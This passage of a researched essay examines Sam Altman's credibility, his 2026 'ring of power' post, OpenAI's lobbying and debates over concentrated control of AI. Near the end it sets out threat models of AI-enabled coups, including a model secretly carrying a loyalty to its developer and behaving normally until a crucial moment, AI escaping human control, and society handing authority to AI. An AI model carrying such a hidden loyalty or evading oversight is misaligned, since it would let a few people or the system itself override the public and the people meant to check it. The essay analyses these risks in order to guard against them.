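Some evidence favors Altman. In September 2026, he ruled out listing OpenAI's shares that year, citing the company's safety and alignment work, according to Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*. Delaying a listing can be expensive, so it is stronger evidence than another promise would be, though a company may also have commercial reasons to wait.

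### Regulation and talk of risk

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI systems and revoke licences when necessary. At TED, he said that he had since learned more about how government works and no longer thought this was quite the right policy, but he still wanted outside safety testing of very advanced models. A month after TED, he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing AI would be disastrous. OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government.

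There are good arguments against licensing, and changing one's mind about it isn't corrupt. When Altman proposed it in 2023, some critics accused him of trying to shut out smaller competitors, so it would be unfair to treat both his support and his later opposition as proof of bad faith. The evidence of private lobbying is more damaging. The *New Yorker* investigation found that Altman quietly lobbied against regulation while welcoming it in public, and Mother Jones (2026) cites reporting that OpenAI pressed the European Union to weaken its AI law.

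In April 2026, OpenAI published policy proposals that included audits of AI models, incident reporting and plans for containing dangerous systems. Critics quoted by Mowshowitz dismissed the document as public relations, because OpenAI's leaders were spending tens of millions of dollars on political campaigns against AI regulation. Adrien Ecoffet, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the proposals, said that scepticism was reasonable and that OpenAI would have to do much more.

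Altman's language about risk has changed as well. In 2015 he wrote that a superhuman AI might wipe people out simply because it didn't care about them. In June 2025 he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that "we'll all get better stuff". He still said that alignment was unsolved, but compared the problem to the algorithms that keep people scrolling on social media. This may be a sincere change of view after years of releasing models without a catastrophe, though it's also convenient for someone selling them. Mowshowitz objects to Altman's claim that AGI won't change life much, but that claim is even weaker evidence of corruption, because people can be wrong about the future for many reasons.

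### Altman's motives

Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people, and most described Altman as having a relentless drive for power. One board member said Altman wanted badly to be liked but had "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving people. Sue Yoon, a former board member, thought he could convince himself of whatever he was saying in his sales pitches, but didn't consider him a Machiavellian villain.

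Many of the people who distrust Altman now compete with him. Dario Amodei, who wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. Sutskever and Murati have their own AI companies, and Musk has xAI. But competition can't explain everything they said, because Amodei wrote notes while still at OpenAI and Sutskever wrote his memos before he had a rival company.

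No decisive document settled the matter at trial either. Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no conclusive evidence had appeared, and the judge said the case would depend on whom the jurors believed. The jurors never had to decide whom to believe, because of the deadline.

Some of the worst allegations also predate ChatGPT and most of Altman's power. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. When they asked for evidence, he said he had heard things, but he never provided any. Amodei says that during the negotiations over Microsoft's first investment, announced in 2019, Altman denied that a contract clause existed until Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

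If these accounts are right, they are bad for Altman but don't fit the Ring very well, because they suggest he already behaved this way when he had much less power. Altman reportedly said something similar after the firing, when the board pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception: "I can't change my personality." He doesn't recall saying it. Sutskever suspected that jobs like Altman's attract people who are interested in power, in which case the problem starts with who gets the job.

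The broken computing pledge and the reversal on licensing fit Musk's charge better, because Altman's public commitments weakened as OpenAI became more powerful. He admitted mistakes in a blog post in April 2026, as he had at TED. That month's *New Yorker* article reports that the magazine asked him whether running an AI company required an unusual degree of integrity. He used to answer yes without qualification, but this time he said that many businesses could have a huge impact on society. He later sent a statement saying that the job did require unusual integrity.

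## Altman's 2026 ring comparison and the argument over who should control AI

Early on 10 April 2026, nearly a year after the TED interview, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It bounced off and hurt nobody, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. Altman responded with a blog post about the attack, his own mistakes and the future of AI. He suggested that the recent *New Yorker* investigation, which he called "incendiary", had put him in more danger. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that he later took that word back.

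In the post, Altman used the ring comparison himself to explain the "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies. He wrote that once people see AGI they can't unsee it. He compared the effect to the ring of power and wrote that it "makes people do crazy things", in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. By the ring he meant "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'" rather than AGI itself. The only solution he could think of was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". The two ways he named to do this were giving individuals more power and making sure the democratic system stays in control.

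When Musk said in 2023 that Altman had the ring of power, he meant power Altman already held. In Altman's version, the Ring is an ambition that anyone in the industry might have. This fairly describes OpenAI's early history, when Altman and Musk both wanted to get ahead of Google and then fell out over who would be in charge. It also makes the charge less personal. Altman admitted in the post that he was averse to conflict and had handled the old board badly. But his remark about what AGI does to people in general doesn't answer Anderson's question about whether he felt the Ring's pull.

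Tolkien's characters destroy the Ring rather than share it. Altman was proposing to share the technology and give up the ambition to control it alone, which is closer to the novel than PC Gamer's joke that he wanted to share the Ring like "an AGI hula hoop". But nobody can check whether someone has given up an ambition, and OpenAI could end up with sole control of AGI even if it sincerely didn't want it. Altman would be more convincing if he gave somebody outside the company the power to stop it.

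Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power". PC Gamer asked why an unelected leader should be a stakeholder at all if the aim is to democratise AI. This objection goes too far, because democracies let companies and unions argue for what they want. But not having all the power is a very low standard, because a company could meet it and still be able to ignore everyone else.

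Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* welcomed Altman's promise to work within the democratic process, then compared it with what OpenAI had done when legislatures tried to regulate AI. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047 and sent a sheriff to the home of a nonprofit advocate for SB 53, a later California transparency bill. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He thought Altman was essentially agreeing with his harshest critics that OpenAI shouldn't build superintelligence on its own authority, while avoiding any meaningful democratic control when it came time to pass laws. A company can oppose a particular bill and still believe in democracy, but that belief is harder to take seriously if the company opposes most of the bills that would bind it.

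### Kushner's Ring and Wagner's

Josh Kushner, whose firm Thrive Capital invests in OpenAI, used the ring image differently when speaking about the 2023 attempt to fire Altman. He said that "Sam, Greg, OpenAI have the Ring" and that everyone would do whatever they could to take it. When an interviewer asked whether power corrupts, Kushner said yes but didn't say whom he had in mind, according to Business Insider's *Josh Kushner uses 'Lord of the Rings'*.

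Kushner's Ring makes its owner a target, which is more like Richard Wagner's ring than Tolkien's. In *Das Rheingold*, the first opera of his *Ring* cycle, the god Wotan steals the ring from the dwarf Alberich, who curses it to torment its owner with worry and everyone else with envy. In *Wagner, Tolkien, and the Tech Bros*, the political theorist Corey Robin replied to the critic Michiko Kakutani, who had puzzled over why Silicon Valley loves Tolkien when he had a horror of technology and power politics. Robin pointed out that Wagner had expressed the same horror and that the two works mirror each other in many ways. Wagner's curse fits Altman's account of the AI industry fairly well, because it also drives people who have never held the ring to do crazy things.

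### Why a good leader isn't enough

The best argument against letting a few people control AI is that it could let them seize or abuse power without needing other people's help. This argument doesn't depend on power corrupting anyone. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police, clerks and engineers, any of whom could refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. If AI can do their jobs, a dictator no longer needs them. If only a few companies have AI that is good enough, the people who run those companies, or a government that commands them, could do things that used to require thousands of willing helpers.

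A kind leader doesn't solve this, because everyone else would depend on the leader staying kind, and on the next leader being kind too.

Researchers who study AI-enabled coups worry about several routes to power. The head of a government or company could replace officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer could hide a loyalty to itself in a model that other organisations, perhaps including an army, then adopt without knowing. This would be hard to detect because the model could behave normally until the crucial moment. A small group inside a lab could also use its best model for hacking, strategy or weapons design before anyone outside had anything comparable.

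The staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023 illustrates the kind of check that would disappear if a company no longer needed its employees. Employees got Altman reinstated by threatening to leave a company that couldn't function without them. It's an awkward example, because they used their power to defeat the board, which was supposed to be the check on Altman. But employees who can force a board to take back a chief executive can probably also force one out.

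One person's refusal usually achieves much less. PC Gamer mentions a hardware leader who left OpenAI in March 2026 over its contracts with the US government, which continued afterwards. The leader was worried about surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation.

In autumn 2026 the labs still needed their best people. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI and other leading companies who challenge executives and shape policy. Any deal the companies strike with each other or with Washington will also have to satisfy these researchers. But the group is much smaller than the 700 or so employees who threatened to leave OpenAI in 2023, and OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers a week after the newsletter came out.

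Anthropic says that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Someone still has to decide what to build and check that it works, so this doesn't mean Anthropic could do without 90% of its engineers. But a walkout would hurt the company less as AI takes over more of this work.

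AI systems might refuse too. A company could train its models to reject unlawful orders, even from its own chief executive. But whoever controls the training could remove this behaviour, so it would be a dependable check only if outsiders could inspect the training.

### One project or several

Competition is the most obvious reason to doubt that a few people could act unchecked. Several companies are building advanced AI. If one behaves badly, its customers can go elsewhere, and its rivals can help governments and the public resist it. This check works as long as the companies stay roughly level and don't collude. It would stop working if one company used AI to speed up its research and left the others behind.

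In the foreword to the second edition of *The Lord of the Rings*, Tolkien wrote that if the plot had followed the Second World War, Sauron's enemies would have seized the Ring and used it against him. Saruman, having failed to get it, would have made a great ring of his own. Tolkien thought the hobbits would have fared badly.

Some people would prefer a single Western AGI project because competing labs have a reason to hurry and skimp on safety, while a single project could slow down when its researchers found a problem. Having fewer projects would also make it easier to agree on safety standards.

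Critics have compared such a project to the One Ring. If it succeeded, everyone else would be at the mercy of the people running it, whatever their intentions, and many would never have agreed to this. The critics also give ordinary reasons why the project might become corrupt. People behave well partly because others reward them for it, punish them when they don't, and tell them when they are wrong. Someone too powerful to punish feels less of this pressure and hears less bad news. The project would also attract people who wanted power.

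Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively sides with the critics. The research group finds it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would probably be bad because it risks concentrating power. The group is keener on safeguards that would help in either case.

People who expect competing labs to lose control of their AI systems may accept a single powerful project as the lesser danger, while anyone who thinks the labs can probably keep control should worry more about who is giving the orders. A single project that trained the most powerful models could spread the benefits by licensing them to many companies on equal terms, but it could still cut off any company it disliked.

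### What company rules can do

A company can also limit its leaders through its own rules. OpenAI has its Foundation, while Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, divides control between a trust and its seven co-founders. Fortune reported in October that the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and that the trustees are not allowed to directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, the co-founders have 50.1% of the votes through a single share held by a company of theirs. They lose this control if the number of them in that company stays below three for 90 days.

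This structure makes it hard for investors to push Anthropic to put profit ahead of safety, and having seven founders is better than having one. But it gives the public no say and ordinary shareholders almost none. The trust's power also depends on people accepting its decisions in a crisis, and OpenAI's staff refused to accept their own board's decision in 2023.

### Sharing AI widely

On 26 April, about two weeks after the attack, Altman set out his alternative in *Our principles* (2026). He wrote that either a few companies will use and control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way. He wants OpenAI to give as many people as possible access to truly general AI, and he doesn't want AI labs to make all the key decisions. OpenAI has also said it doesn't want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals".

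But having access to AI is different from controlling it. People who use ChatGPT don't decide how it behaves or who may use it, and they can't use models that OpenAI keeps to itself. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees at top AI companies consider certain models they are developing too powerful ever to release. If the companies agree, their own staff will have stronger AI than everyone else, however many people have an account.

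Releasing everything would be dangerous in other ways. Altman's example is a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. Widely available hacking tools could also help a small group disrupt a government at a vulnerable moment, so sharing AI doesn't even rule out coups. Altman proposes strengthening society's defences, for instance by developing countermeasures that work against any pathogen and using AI to secure important software. However, he can "imagine periods in the future" when OpenAI would have to give up some empowerment for more resilience.

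This exception makes sense, but it gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. Altman promises to be transparent about when and why the company changes its principles. He also expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and other labs to solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't say any of them could overrule OpenAI's decisions about when to restrict access.

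In August 2026, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he was worried a handful of companies or people would control AI and nobody else would have a say. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* reports that he was also worried about AI escaping human control, and thought that fear of this could help concentrate power. This is plausible, since frightened people may be glad to let a few experts restrict access to the technology. But the argument also suits a company that sells AI to the public, and it doesn't show that the fear of AI escaping human control is mistaken.

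Mowshowitz has a more basic objection to sharing. If everyone had a superintelligent AI that did what its owner wanted, he argues, people who let their AI make all their decisions would do better than people who didn't. Everyone would then feel they had to hand over control, and humans would soon be irrelevant. He agrees with Altman that no person or small group should control superintelligence, but he thinks sharing it wouldn't be enough and that nobody yet knows what else is needed. His prediction assumes fierce competition that laws wouldn't restrain. Still, it shows that preventing a few people from controlling AI wouldn't guarantee that people in general stayed in control.

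### The dispute over control by AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions over to AI. Mills reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Rival executives were already attacking such ideas without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at that month's DealBook Summit. Musk had talked about the ring of power at the same event three years earlier.

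Mills supported the story with past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He had also imagined AI systems leading research and giving orders to humans, and, as one possible future, an economy in which AI distributes resources. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

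Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, also quotes Amodei's complaint about rivals who repeat slogans like "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products".

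Amodei has a point about the slogans. His company and its rivals are automating increasingly complex work, and he and Altman say very similar things about democratic control. His distinction between governing and doing a task is clear enough for a self-driving car, but less clear for a system that advises a government or does most of a country's research. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that in five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Voters in such a world could keep all their legal powers but have little idea how to use them. Altman's suggestion at TED that AI could talk to everyone on Earth and learn their collective preferences is also hard to classify, because it could help people govern themselves, but the AI would be interpreting what they wanted.

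Neither side said much about which humans should be in control. One executive commanding an army of obedient AI systems would count as human control, and so would an elected parliament overseeing them. An AI system that took orders from no one would end its builders' power without giving that power to the public. A human coup carried out with AI could also make it easier for a system with its own aims to take over, because the plotters would want systems that obey without question and would have little reason to test them carefully.

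Protecting against one danger can make the other worse. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, which is meant to stop AI from taking control. But if AI obeys whoever is in charge, it won't provide the check that soldiers and officials once did by refusing orders. A partial solution is to train AI to refuse seriously unlawful orders without taking further action. Refusing an order wouldn't put AI in control, just as a soldier who won't fire on a crowd doesn't end up governing the country. Someone would still have to decide which orders count as unlawful, and the companies that train the models now make most of those decisions.
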